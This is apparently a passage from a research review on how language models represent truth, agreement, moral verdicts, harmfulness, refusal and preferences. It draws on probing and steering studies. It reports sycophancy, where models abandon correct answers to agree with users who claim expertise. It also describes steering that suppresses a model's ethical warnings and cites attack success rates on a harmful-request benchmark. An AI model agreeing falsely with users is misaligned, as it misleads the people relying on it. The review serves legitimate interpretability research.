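Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily, can separate what a model believes from what it agrees with. Ying and colleagues used conversations in which the user claims expertise, such as a mathematics PhD from Berkeley, and states an answer to a science question. They compared cases in which the model dropped its earlier answer to agree with cases in which it already held the user's answer. The model agrees in both, so a detector of agreement should score about 0.5 at telling them apart, while a detector of belief should score near 1. Probes trained on factual statements scored 0.62 in the post-trained 70B Llama and 0.59 in the 8B one, compared with 0.74 in both base models.

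The low scores seem to favour the assent reading, but an expert's opinion is evidence, so the model may sometimes have changed its belief. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, made this less likely by using simple sums and facts that the model got right when no one offered an opinion. They compared the model's agreement with a user's false claims, such as "I believe 18 − 12 = 5", to its agreement with true ones.

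In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with a truth and agreeing with a falsehood had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, as though the model represented only agreement. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30. Steering along either direction changed one kind of agreement and had little effect on the other. The model therefore distinguished the two kinds, but only from the middle layers onwards, so a factual probe taken from an early layer could transfer to moral verdicts just by detecting agreement.

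*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) also reports separate subspaces for sycophantic and factual agreement, at layer 8 of the model it tested. Steering reduced sycophantic agreement and left most factual agreement intact, even though the steering direction overlapped about equally with both subspaces. A selective effect from steering is therefore not enough to show that the direction is specific to one kind of agreement.

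The token at which researchers measure activations also matters. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* that a user's stated opinion reaches the last token of the prompt in early layers and biases the answer the model retrieves. Many studies take their activations from this token, including the one that found the Valence-Assent Axis. If a user has expressed a moral opinion, a probe there may detect that opinion.

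Another way to separate truth from the expected answer is to make the expected answer false. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1, to report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true and expected answers are always the same, so training a probe only on these conversations can't determine which one it detects. In conversations with rivals, the two answers are always opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the expected answer add up to 1.

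In a Gemma model trained by reinforcement learning to play this game, the ally-trained probe scored 0.006 for truth on rivals, but a probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. The low score therefore didn't mean that the model had stopped representing the true number. Jayabahu randomized which letter stood for which number, so that the probe couldn't succeed by detecting the letter. However, the number appears in the prompt, so the probe may read a stored copy of it rather than anything like a belief.

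The transfer from facts to morals is ambiguous in the same way. The user in FLEED's factual items asks for a fact, so a false claim disobeys the user, and a truth probe could have learned to detect obedience instead. Such a probe would also transfer to moral verdicts, because a user would expect an assistant to give the accepted ones.

von Klinski and colleagues showed that this is a realistic worry. They asked for the answer to a sum in square brackets, then compared a correct reply in the wrong format, "(13)", with a wrong reply in the right format, "[11]". The chat-format probe, whose training data also had a user asking for a fact, scored 0.105, so it ranked the obedient falsehoods above the disobedient truths in nearly every case.

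They fixed the problem by adding yes/no questions to the training data, with a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that required the factually wrong answer. The new probe scored 1.00 on the tests of likelihood and obedience. They also had the model play characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and followed each character's instructions with both correct and incorrect replies. On these replies, the new probe scored 0.976 and the chat-format probe scored 0.885. Llama 3.3 therefore encodes factual truth separately from the expected answer, but finding it requires carefully chosen training data. No one seems to have tested the new probe on moral verdicts.

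### Moral value in other ratings

Valence is harder to remove than assent because it is in the subject matter as well as the reply. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, studied how moral value affects nonmoral judgments. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very good to very bad, such as donating a kidney and selling fake cancer medication, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In a second set, they replaced the errors with an irrelevant object, such as a watch, that ranged from cheap to expensive.

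People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05) across the sentences with errors. The correlation was 0.46 in Qwen2.5 7B, 0.39 in the 72B version, 0.40 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.33 in Gemma 2 9B. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water. The large closed models did not show this effect for grammar.

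In some models, morality influenced ratings of economic value more than ratings of grammar. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of economic value had a correlation of 0.73 with human moral ratings but only about 0.3 with retail price. For GPT-5.4 nano, a small closed model, the correlation with moral ratings was 0.46. Grammar and price did not have a similar effect on the models' moral ratings, which were close to people's.

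Cho and colleagues found the same overlap inside the models. They computed a moral direction from 48 good and 48 bad actions and a grammar direction from correct and incorrect sentences, then scored test sentences on both. In Qwen2.5 7B, the two scores had a correlation of 0.75 at layer 21. The overlap with economic value was positive in some early layers but reached −0.80 at layer 17. Base models showed both overlaps too, so post-training did not create them. Cho and colleagues suggest that models learn the overlap because English uses "good" for many kinds of value.

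They then tested whether the moral direction caused the confusion. For a moral direction v of length 1, they changed each activation x to

x′ = x − 2(x · v)v

which reverses the moral component and doesn't merely remove it. This made Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings worse, lowering their correlation with published human ratings from 0.92 to 0.68. Its grammar ratings improved, and the correlation between its economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. The researchers chose reversal because simple removal did not give reliable results, so the repair may partly come from overcorrecting.

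Likelihood could again explain the correlation between moral and grammar ratings, since both ungrammatical sentences and descriptions of terrible acts are rare. In Qwen2.5 7B, grammar ratings fell as perplexity rose (a correlation of −0.59), but moral ratings were hardly related to perplexity (−0.15). Cho and colleagues also rewrote the sentences so that perplexity was similar at every level of grammar, and the correlation between the two ratings was still 0.40.

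Reversing the moral direction improved the grammar ratings, whereas it should have ruined them if grammar and morality had a single representation. This suggests that the model has separate information about grammar and that moral value interferes with it. Cho and colleagues did not test factual truth, but truth is another kind of correctness, and the model might likewise represent it separately while moral value interferes. A factual probe would then give "Penicillin has saved millions of lives" a higher score than "Smallpox has killed millions of people", although both are true. Reversing the moral direction should reduce that gap without harming the probe's ability to separate true from false.

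Models may not represent valence as a single direction at a single layer. According to *Negative Before Positive*, open models process negative outcomes in early layers and positive ones in middle to late layers. When the study held the topic fixed and changed only whether the outcome was good or bad, the models' responses reversed. A valence control taken from one layer might therefore miss part of the effect.

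### Social approval

A false statement can still be what people want to hear, such as "Most people never lie." *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) compared language models' answers with those of human respondents in the 2020 American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters. On questions with a more socially desirable answer, all three models chose that answer more often on average than the human respondents did. In a 70B Llama, the average gap was small mainly because large gaps in opposite directions cancelled out, so researchers should score each statement separately and not rely on the average.

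For facts, the control is to use these scores to select welcome truths, unwelcome truths, welcome falsehoods and unwelcome falsehoods. Another control separates truth from what a particular person believes. Von Klinski and colleagues told the model to play Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 and may or may not say so. The two probes trained on cities and translations scored 0.62 and 0.79 at ranking the right answer above Nora's, so her belief partly influenced them. The repaired probe scored 1.00.

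Neither control carries over fully to morality, because moral labels record what most people accept. The best available substitute is the survey test from the piracy example, with a factual baseline of facts that the survey shows most people get wrong.

### Varying truth, assent and valence independently

Removing one rival at a time is not enough, because a probe that ignores valence may still detect assent. A better design varies all three properties in the same set of statements. For each statement, let t be +1 if people generally accept the claim and −1 if they reject it, a be +1 if the model answers "yes" and −1 if it answers "no", and v be +1 if the act is pleasant and −1 if it is unpleasant. Suppose each property has its own direction, T, A and V, so that an activation is

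x = tT + aA + vV + noise

In ordinary data, the model says "yes" to accepted claims and "no" to rejected ones, so a equals t. The difference between the average activations of accepted and rejected claims is then

2T + 2A

even if v is balanced, and no amount of data will separate the two parts. If half the accepted claims and half the rejected ones get a "yes", the assent terms cancel and the difference is 2T. The same calculation gives A and V.

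To balance valence, a researcher can pair both good and bad acts with both verdicts. To balance assent, the prompt can instruct the model to give the wrong answer to half of the statements, using letters randomly assigned to "yes" and "no". The instruction should come after the statement, and the researcher should record activations both at the end of the statement and just before the answer. A direction found at the end of the statement can't represent the instructed answer, because the instruction hasn't appeared yet.

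The researcher would then find T (truth), A (agreement) and V (sentiment) from factual statements built in the same way and test each on the moral statements. If T separated accepted from rejected moral verdicts, the model would represent something common to moral and factual correctness other than agreement or sentiment. If only A separated them, the earlier transfer results would probably come from readiness to agree. If only V did, those results would come from how pleasant the acts sound.

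A model instructed to answer a moral question wrongly may treat this as a request to answer as a bad person would. A useful check would adapt Lu's conflict cases to morality by finding acts that the model judges differently from the majority in a survey. These cases would vary the model's judgment without any instruction, although the majority verdict would still measure approval rather than moral truth.

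No one appears to have run the full design on moral claims. The work on expected answers uses sums, facts and secret numbers, and Cho and colleagues varied moral value against grammar and price but not against truth or assent. The ethical items in FLEED would be a convenient starting point because they already pair acts with verdicts. A researcher would need to check the balance between acts and verdicts, have people rate how pleasant each act sounds, and add the instructions to answer wrongly.

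## Locating moral judgment, harm and refusal inside the model

Most of the studies so far started with a direction for truth or agreement and tested whether moral statements fit it. Other researchers have looked for directions that separate good acts from bad ones, one kind of wrong from another, and requests a model refuses from requests it grants. These directions differ from one another, so anyone comparing "the moral direction" with a truth direction has to specify which one they mean.

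### The first moral direction

Work on locating moral judgment inside language models goes back to BERT, an early model that fills in missing words. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and averaged the model's vectors over several wordings. The first principal component of these vectors accounted for 25.64% of their variation and was the only leading component that tracked moral approval well.

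They scored 117 questions along this direction and compared the scores with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students and 234 online participants. The correlations were 0.78 and 0.79. The scores depended on more than the verb. On a scale from −1 to 1, "killing people" scored −1.0 and "killing time" scored 0.4. Some scores were odd, though, such as −0.6 for "eating meat", which the online participants rated 0.8 on average.

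The result depended heavily on the choice of verbs. Schramowski and colleagues picked verbs that earlier research had rated as positive, neutral or negative, so moral tone was likely to be the main way the verbs differed. With random verbs, the first component accounted for only 14.73% of the variation and correlated moderately at best with people's answers. "Steal" and "love" also differ in how pleasant they sound, a problem that the crossed design of acts and verdicts addresses. The researchers describe the direction as reflecting the social norms in the training text, and they warn that it does not show what is actually right.

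### One moral direction or several

Moral foundations theory, from moral psychology, holds that moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns, usually listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. If a model had a single moral direction, probes for the different concerns should all find it.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six probes on OLMo-2 1B, a small open base model from the research institute Ai2. Each probe learned to separate sentences about one moral concern from neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic. The average cosine similarity between the probes was 0.26, and every pair was positive, so the probes were related but did not all detect the same thing.

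To check whether any six probes built this way might overlap a little, Reblitz-Richardson built six more, for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was 0.013. When six non-moral probes all used the same 40 neutral sentences for contrast, their average cosine rose to 0.53, because each probe partly learned to detect the difference from those sentences. The moral probes each had their own matched neutral sentences, so their overlap must come from something else.

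The probes could be detecting emotional charge, since sentences about cruelty or betrayal are more upsetting than neutral ones. Ruling this out would take a set of probes for different emotional but non-moral subjects, which Reblitz-Richardson names as the missing control. The training sets were also small, with 32 pairs of sentences for a probe with 2,049 parameters, and many different directions can separate so few sentences perfectly. Retraining each probe on 200 random resamples gave fairly stable directions from layer 6 onwards but less stable ones before that. In the 7B model, directions from 30 published vignettes had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the original directions. The cosines were positive for all six concerns, but the exact direction depends a lot on the sentences used.

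Moral foundations theory also predicts that the concerns fall into two groups. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind groups together. The probes showed no sign of this split (p-values were between 0.40 and 0.80), but the test could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold. There are only ten ways to divide six concerns into two groups of three, so even a perfect match with the theory would have had a p-value of 0.10. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups.

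Reblitz-Richardson then looked at dilemmas in which two concerns conflict, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. About 12% of each dilemma's direction lay in the plane of its two concerns, compared with 4% for planes of unrelated concerns. The rest may largely reflect style, since the dilemmas were short stories and the single-concern sentences were plain statements.

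Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used a harder comparison in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They contrasted violations of each of the five main concerns with breaches of mere convention and with one another, then tested the resulting directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. All five concerns were separable in all seven base models, although in some cases only slightly better than chance. They also steered these models and their post-trained versions along each direction while the models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers about that concern shifted steadily with steering strength. Yu and colleagues take this as support for the view that morality has several parts and does not all reduce to harm.

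Some evidence suggests that these directions capture more than English words. Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, trained separate probes on English and Chinese sentences in Llama 3.1 and tested each on the other language. The probes transferred well both ways for violations of sanctity but poorly both ways for loyalty. For care, the Chinese probe worked much better on English than the English probe did on Chinese.

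The strongest dissent comes from Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*. In 23 models, they computed the average activation for typical acts in each of ten moral categories, including care, harm, authority and subversion. Care and harm had a positive cosine in 18 of the models, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. Authority and subversion had a positive cosine in 21 models, with an average of 0.65. Only sanctity and degradation were opposed in every model. Linear probes predicting how strongly an act belonged to each category explained at most about a third of the variation.

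These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Obeying an officer and defying one are both about authority, so an average over such acts will mostly capture the topic. The probes in Reblitz-Richardson's study also separated moral from neutral text, not right from wrong. A direction for moral topics is therefore comparable to a direction for geography. The counterpart of a truth direction would represent whether an act is right or wrong, and the evidence for that comes from other experiments.

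### Verdicts across ethical theories

Utilitarians judge an act by its consequences for welfare, deontologists by rules and duties, and virtue ethicists by the character it expresses. A model might have a separate direction for each theory's verdicts or one direction for approval of any kind.

*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports a result between these two. In 13 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the verdicts of six moral systems lay in a shared "endorsement subspace", a small set of directions and their combinations. Each system had its own direction within it. When the researchers intervened on the models, one system's direction could substitute for another's, though not equally well in every case. Ying and colleagues defend a similar mixed answer for truth. Because all six systems are moral, the result doesn't show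 whether endorsing a factual claim uses the same subspace.

Simple transfer tests suggest that moral representations are more fragmented. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes on the five parts of the ETHICS dataset. In Llama 3.3 70B, the deontology probe was 67% accurate on virtue, but the commonsense probe was 51% accurate on justice, where chance is 50%. They argue that a single good/bad axis would have produced uniform transfer. Their later checks weaken this argument. The probes often changed their predictions when the researchers reworded a scenario, and steering along the probes' directions changed whether the models preferred option A or B without making their moral answers more accurate. Each part of ETHICS also has its own template, which may partly explain the transfer failures. The failures are compatible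 with a shared subspace that the probes missed.

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, varied the kind of reasoning independently of the verdict. Half of the questions asked whether an act was acceptable given a rule, and half asked whether it was acceptable given its effects on the people involved. Each half contained equal numbers of permitted and forbidden acts. In Qwen2.5 7B, scores on one direction correlated at 0.90 with the type of question and 0.03 with the verdict, while scores on another correlated at 0.86 with the verdict and 0.02 with the type of question. Shi found much the same pattern in a Llama and a Mistral model.

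The direction for question type probably reflects wording more than ethical theory. On 32 new questions that Shi wrote by hand, the probe identified the type 59% of the time, compared with 75% for a simple keyword search. Scores along this direction also did not predict which style of reasoning the model chose when the prompt was neutral. Shi therefore claims only that the models are sensitive to how someone poses a moral question. The models also have a verdict direction that is nearly independent of this framing, which is more useful for the comparison with truth.

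### Judging an act wrong and declining to help

A chatbot may refuse to help with a burglary because it judges burglary to be wrong, but it could also make that judgment and help anyway, or refuse a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Earlier work had found a direction in models' activations that controls refusal, and researchers often assumed that it also represented harmfulness.

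Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction separate from the refusal direction. Steering along the harmfulness direction led models to interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgment of harmfulness. In a LessWrong post about the work, they add that a model may internally judge an instruction harmless and still refuse it.

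This is the kind of evidence that the tests for belief-like and desire-like representations require, because changing the harmfulness direction alters how the model classifies the request, while changing the refusal direction alters how it responds. A person's beliefs and actions can differ in a similar way, as when someone knows that a dog is friendly but still crosses the street to avoid it.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, extends the result to GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, where the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.16. Steering a 14B Qwen model along the harm direction reversed 33% of its answers about whether something was harmful. A similar result for Llama disappeared when Reblitz-Richardson compared it with equally strong steering along a random direction, so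 the evidence that harm directions control judgments is stronger for some models than for others.

Harmfulness also differs from wrongness. In GPT-OSS, only a fraction of 0.18 of the harm direction lay within the directions that separated moral from neutral text, compared with 0.46 in OLMo-3 7B, a post-trained model from Ai2. A request for a toxin recipe is harmful in a way that a broken promise to a friend usually is not, so it makes sense for a model to represent harmfulness and wrongness separately.

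### When the representations form

Ai2 publishes copies of its models from many points in training, so researchers can see when each representation appears. In the study of the six moral concerns, the probes on OLMo-2 1B started at chance accuracy, with an average cosine of 0.06 between them. After 5,000 training steps, their accuracy was 97% and the average cosine was 0.34. The cosine then fell to 0.29 by step 36,000. So the overlap between moral concerns formed early, while the model was only learning to predict text.

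Reblitz-Richardson followed a broader set of moral directions through the training of OLMo-3 7B. This "moral subspace" combines three directions, derived separately from short moral stories, fables and ETHICS. Each direction separates moral passages, such as "She returned the extra change the cashier had handed her by mistake", from neutral ones, such as a version in which she only counts the change. After 1,000 steps, the subspace already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 with its form at the end of pretraining, and this later rose to 0.999.

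Supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the model on example responses, then rotated the direction by about 40 degrees, lowering its cosine with the pretrained version to 0.757. The later stages of post-training, which used preferences and reinforcement learning, barely changed it, and the cosine stayed between 0.757 and 0.759.

Refusal developed differently. Reblitz-Richardson compared the direction separating refused from granted requests in the finished model with the direction for the same contrast in the base model. Their cosine similarity was 0.155, while almost all comparable random directions stayed below 0.070, so the base model had a weak precursor. But the precursor did not move towards the final refusal direction as pretraining continued. Most of the refusal direction therefore seems to come from post-training.

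The paper contrasts this 0.155 with the 0.999 for the moral subspace, but the 0.999 measures stability within pretraining. A fairer comparison sets the base model against the finished model in both cases, which gives 0.757 for the moral subspace and 0.155 for the refusal direction. The gap is still large, but some of it may be due to where the measurements came from. Reblitz-Richardson took the moral directions from ordinary text and the refusal direction from a control token just before the reply, and pretraining does little to teach a base model what that token means.

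Other studies also found that post-training adjusts existing moral representations. The workshop paper on ethical theories found the endorsement subspace in base models and reported that supervised fine-tuning reshaped it, while later preference training did not. Yu and colleagues found that the effect differed between developers' models. Post-training made violations of care easier to distinguish in Llama 3.1 8B but made all five moral concerns harder to distinguish in Qwen2.5 7B.

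### Where refusal and judgment meet

The finished model decides whether to refuse and makes its moral judgment at the same token, the last one before its reply. Reblitz-Richardson could therefore compare two directions there, one separating refusal from compliance and one separating approving from disapproving moral judgments. The cosine similarity between them was 0.10 in OLMo, 0.32 in Qwen and 0.08 in Llama.

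Activations at this token vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, so even unrelated directions can have large cosines. By chance, 95% of cosines between unrelated directions would fall below 0.41 in OLMo, 0.42 in Qwen and 0.51 in Llama. All three measured cosines are below those limits, although Qwen's is close, and its margin depends on how one scales the activations. The refusal and judgment directions are therefore no more alike than unrelated directions would be, but this doesn't show that the two decisions are unrelated.

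To find out what each decision depends on, Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations in OLMo between similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, and measured how far this moved the refusal signal and the judgment signal. There were 42 such pairs. In one, the harmful request was for help embezzling an employer's money and the harmless one was for help managing it honestly. Reblitz-Richardson then repeated the swap using only the part of the activation that lay along a set of moral directions, and increased the number of directions from 1 to 16.

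If judgment and refusal drew on the same moral information, both signals should have responded more as the number of directions grew. The judgment signal did, and with 16 directions the restricted swap reproduced 66% of the full effect. For refusal, the swap reproduced 27% of the full effect with three directions and 24% with 16, while the harm direction alone reproduced 33%. Refusal in OLMo therefore seems to depend on a signal of harm, with about three-quarters of its input lying outside the moral directions.

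The table shows how the other models compared. The last three columns give the share of the full effect that the restricted swap reproduced. Reblitz-Richardson treats OLMo as the causal test and the others as checks on whether the result generalises.

| Model | Cosine of refusal and judgment | Refusal, moral directions | Judgment, moral directions | Refusal, harm direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
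| OLMo-3 7B | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.32 | 0.54 | about 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

Llama does not fit the OLMo pattern, because its refusals depended on the broad moral directions about as much as its judgments did. Qwen fell between the two, and the experiment had too few pairs of requests (19) to settle which model it resembled more. The evidence for GPT-OSS is only correlational, and it links refusal more to harm than to the remaining moral directions.

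Of the three models, Llama had the least aligned refusal and judgment directions, yet its two decisions drew on much the same information. Two outputs can therefore have a common source even when the cosine similarity between their directions is low. Likewise, perpendicular moral and factual directions just before the reply would not show that the model reached the two kinds of judgment separately.

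The OLMo result is less certain than the percentages suggest. On one measure of the gap between judgment and refusal, the 95% interval was −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. OLMo also refused only about 17% of the most serious requests in a graded test, so the internal signal tracked in the experiment often did not lead to a refusal.

### Two things that "values" could mean

A model can contain something that resembles moral knowledge and something that works like a trained disposition, and the two are only partly connected. The moral directions form while the model is learning to predict text, before developers reward it for good conduct. The refusal direction, which controls whether the model complies with a request, forms mostly in post-training. This fits Butlin's argument that reinforcement learning is a more plausible source of desire-like states than prediction.

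Neither label fits perfectly. "Moral knowledge" may be knowledge of which sentences concern morality, or of what people condemn. No one has applied the survey test to these directions. Refusal may be too simple to count as a desire. If it responds mainly to signs of harm, it could be closer to a reflex than to a preference about how things go. A preference should also influence choices between permitted tasks, and researchers have used such choices to look for the preference direction examined in the next section.

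When a developer says that training has improved a model's values, this could mean that the model gives better moral verdicts or that it behaves better when asked for help with something harmful. Li and colleagues found that one can improve without the other. They trained four models on the same 251,334 human moral judgments in two ways. A standard method, which makes preferred responses more likely, quickly raised the accuracy of the models' moral verdicts to between 69% and 78% but left their internal arrangement of moral categories almost unchanged. On HarmBench, which tests resistance to harmful requests, the share of successful attempts against the 8B Qwen model rose by about 11 percentage points.

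The other method adjusted the activations, without rewarding any responses, so that acts people judge similarly had similar representations. The models' moral verdicts improved only slightly, if at all, but the attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 26.17% to 14.72% in the same Qwen model. A control with shuffled labels lowered it by only 2.34 points, so most of the effect depended on the content of the human judgments. In this case, changing how a model represents moral categories improved its behavior more than teaching it the right answers did. Training may therefore be able to strengthen the connection between moral representation and refusal.

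### The missing comparison with truth

These directions separate moral from neutral text, permitted from forbidden acts, harmful from harmless requests, or refusal from compliance. None of them separates true from false factual statements. Reblitz-Richardson's non-moral controls included tense and grammar but no probe for truth. No study appears to have measured the angle between a factual truth direction and the harm, refusal or judgment direction in the same model. The closest work is still Ying and colleagues' comparison of factual probes with probes for ethical verdicts.

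The judgment direction would be the best starting point for a comparison with factual beliefs. Reblitz-Richardson computed it by comparing approving and disapproving replies to items with the same accepted answer, so it follows the model's own verdict. It could still represent assent, so a researcher would have to balance assent, as in the design at the end of the previous section, and then compute a truth direction at the same token from the model's judgments of factual claims.

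The cosine between a model's directions for factual truth and moral judgment would be hard to interpret, since values of 0.4 can occur by chance. Swapping activations would tell us more. Suppose we swapped the part of the activation that distinguishes "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Spain". If this also changed the model's verdict on theft, the two kinds of judgment would share a mechanism that the model uses. If it changed only factual answers, and a swap between two moral claims changed only moral ones, that would be much stronger evidence for separate representations than any cosine.

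## Checking for a preference representation

A model may refuse a harmful request by reflex, but to choose between two harmless ones it needs some way of ranking them. Researchers can look for a representation of that ranking by offering the model many pairs of options, inferring a full ranking from its choices, and searching its activations for a direction that predicts the ranking. In two models, a direction found this way also separates true statements from false ones, a finding that bears directly on whether facts and values share a representation.

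### Turning choices into utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed models two descriptions of the world at a time, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which they would prefer, requiring an answer of "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first, and recorded how often it chose each one.

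They then fitted a Thurstonian model to these frequencies. It supposes that the value of an option varies a little from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with average μ and variance σ², and that the language model picks whichever option has the higher value at that moment. The average μ is the option's utility. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

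where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose a model picks writing a poem over solving a maths problem 69% of the time, and solving the maths problem over drafting a phishing email 84% of the time. If every variance is ½, the square root of the sum of any two variances is 1. Φ(0.5) is about 0.69 and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the poem's utility is 0.5 above the maths problem's, which is 1 above the email's. Only the differences matter, so we can set the email's utility to 0, the maths problem's to 1 and the poem's to 1.5.

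These numbers predict that the model will pick the poem over the email Φ(1.5) = 93% of the time. If it does so only 88% of the time, no set of utilities reproduces all three frequencies exactly, so the fit uses the utilities that make the observed choices most likely. These are about 1.3, 0.9 and 0, which predict frequencies of 66%, 82% and 90%. If the model had instead picked the email over the poem 60% of the time, its preferences would have been circular and no utilities would have fit well. A good fit is therefore evidence that the choices are coherent.

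Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities for 500 outcomes in 23 models. The fit was better in larger models, and in the largest, fewer than 1% of preference triples were cyclic (A over B, B over C, but C over A). When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Linear probes predicted the utilities from activations, and did so more accurately in larger models.

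A utility summarises choices, and a model could choose consistently without anything like wanting. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests this by checking whether models try harder for outcomes they prefer. It fitted utilities that predicted more than 85% of held-out choices, then told the models that if their work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that ranked either high or low in their utilities. The paper reports that preferences that predict choices can fail to work as incentives. A person who cared about the outcome would probably have tried harder.

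### A direction that predicts and changes choices

Gilg and colleagues applied the method to tasks the model could carry out. Their 6,000 prompts included real requests to ChatGPT, competition maths problems, harmful requests and requests that set one value against another. For Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, they fitted a utility to each task, trained a linear probe on 5,000 tasks and tested it on the other 1,000. The activations came from the end of a user message containing a single task, so they held no information about any competing option.

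The probe's predictions correlated with the held-out utilities at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen. To check that the probe was not just recognising topics, Gilg and colleagues also trained probes on 13 of their 14 topics and tested them on the one left out. The correlations fell slightly, to 0.834 in Gemma and 0.872 in Qwen.

They also trained a probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a passage into a vector summarising its content, to measure how well a task's description alone can predict the chatbot's preferences. The probes on both chatbots predicted preferences better than this one did, and the margin grew when the test topics were new. However, the encoder is not a purely descriptive baseline, because Gilg and colleagues trained its probe on the same utilities, and that probe may have used any evaluative information the encoder contains.

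The probe's scores also changed with the model's preferences. When prompts told the model that it liked or disliked a subject (for example, "you adore cheese"), the change in the probe's scores for tasks about that subject correlated at about 0.95 with the change in the model's choices.

To test whether the direction influences choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations of one task in a pair and subtracted it from those of the other. In Gemma, at layer 23, the probability of choosing the steered task rose from about 0.01 at the most negative strength to about 0.99 at the most positive. A random direction of the same length had no effect. The swing was about as large when one task was harmful and the other benign. Gilg and colleagues chose the strongest setting after seeing the results, so the endpoints are exploratory, but that could hardly account for a swing that large.

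Erasing the direction left Gemma's choice unchanged in 98% to 99% of pairs, compared with 75% to 96% for a random direction. Other parts of the activations must carry enough information for the model to choose without this direction. Gilg and colleagues therefore claim only that a preference direction exists, not that it is the only one.

The direction also affects what Gemma says about right and wrong. Gilg and colleagues wrote long business requests that hid an ethical problem, such as a finance chief tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition, and harmless versions of the same requests. Adding the direction to the tokens that described the problem suppressed the warning the model otherwise gave. Subtracting it from the matching tokens in the harmless versions made the model report an ethical problem 49% of the time, compared with 0% without steering and 2% when they steered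 on a neutral passage elsewhere in the prompt. Making a passage less favoured was therefore enough to produce moral criticism of it. A non-cognitivist would expect this, but the direction may encode a judgment of wrongness as well as a preference.

Steering failed on Qwen, where it moved choices by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Much stronger steering did not help. Yet the probe predicted utilities slightly better in Qwen than at Gemma's steering layer (0.946 against 0.874). The test used only ten pairs of tasks. Qwen is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a selected part of the network, and Gilg and colleagues note that steering along one direction has weaker effects in such models. So the direction tracks preferences in Qwen, but there is no good evidence that it drives them.

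Work on pain and pleasure shows a similar gap between what probes can detect and what steering can change. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to choose 1, 2 or 3 and earn that many points, but attached a described pain to choosing 3 or a described pleasure to choosing 2. The model almost always avoided 3 when it came with pain. Probes separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly from the first layer or two, but a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.741, and the researchers did not test the probes on new prompts. Steering towards pleasure raised the model's preference for 2 over 3 by 0.94 on a logarithmic scale, while steering along a direction that feeds straight into the choice of digit raised it by about 50. The model clearly represents which word it has read, but the direction the researchers found is only weakly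 connected to its avoidance of pain.

### True statements, lies and an evil persona

Gilg and colleagues trained their probe only on choices between tasks, but it also separated true statements from false ones. They took commonsense claims that both models got right three times out of three, and either asked the model to say the claim or placed it in the model's own reply. The average scores of true and false claims differed by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these differences correspond to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.82. Probes that Ying and colleagues trained on truth scored above 0.95 on the kinds of statement they were trained on, so the preference probe is a decent truth detector but not an excellent one.

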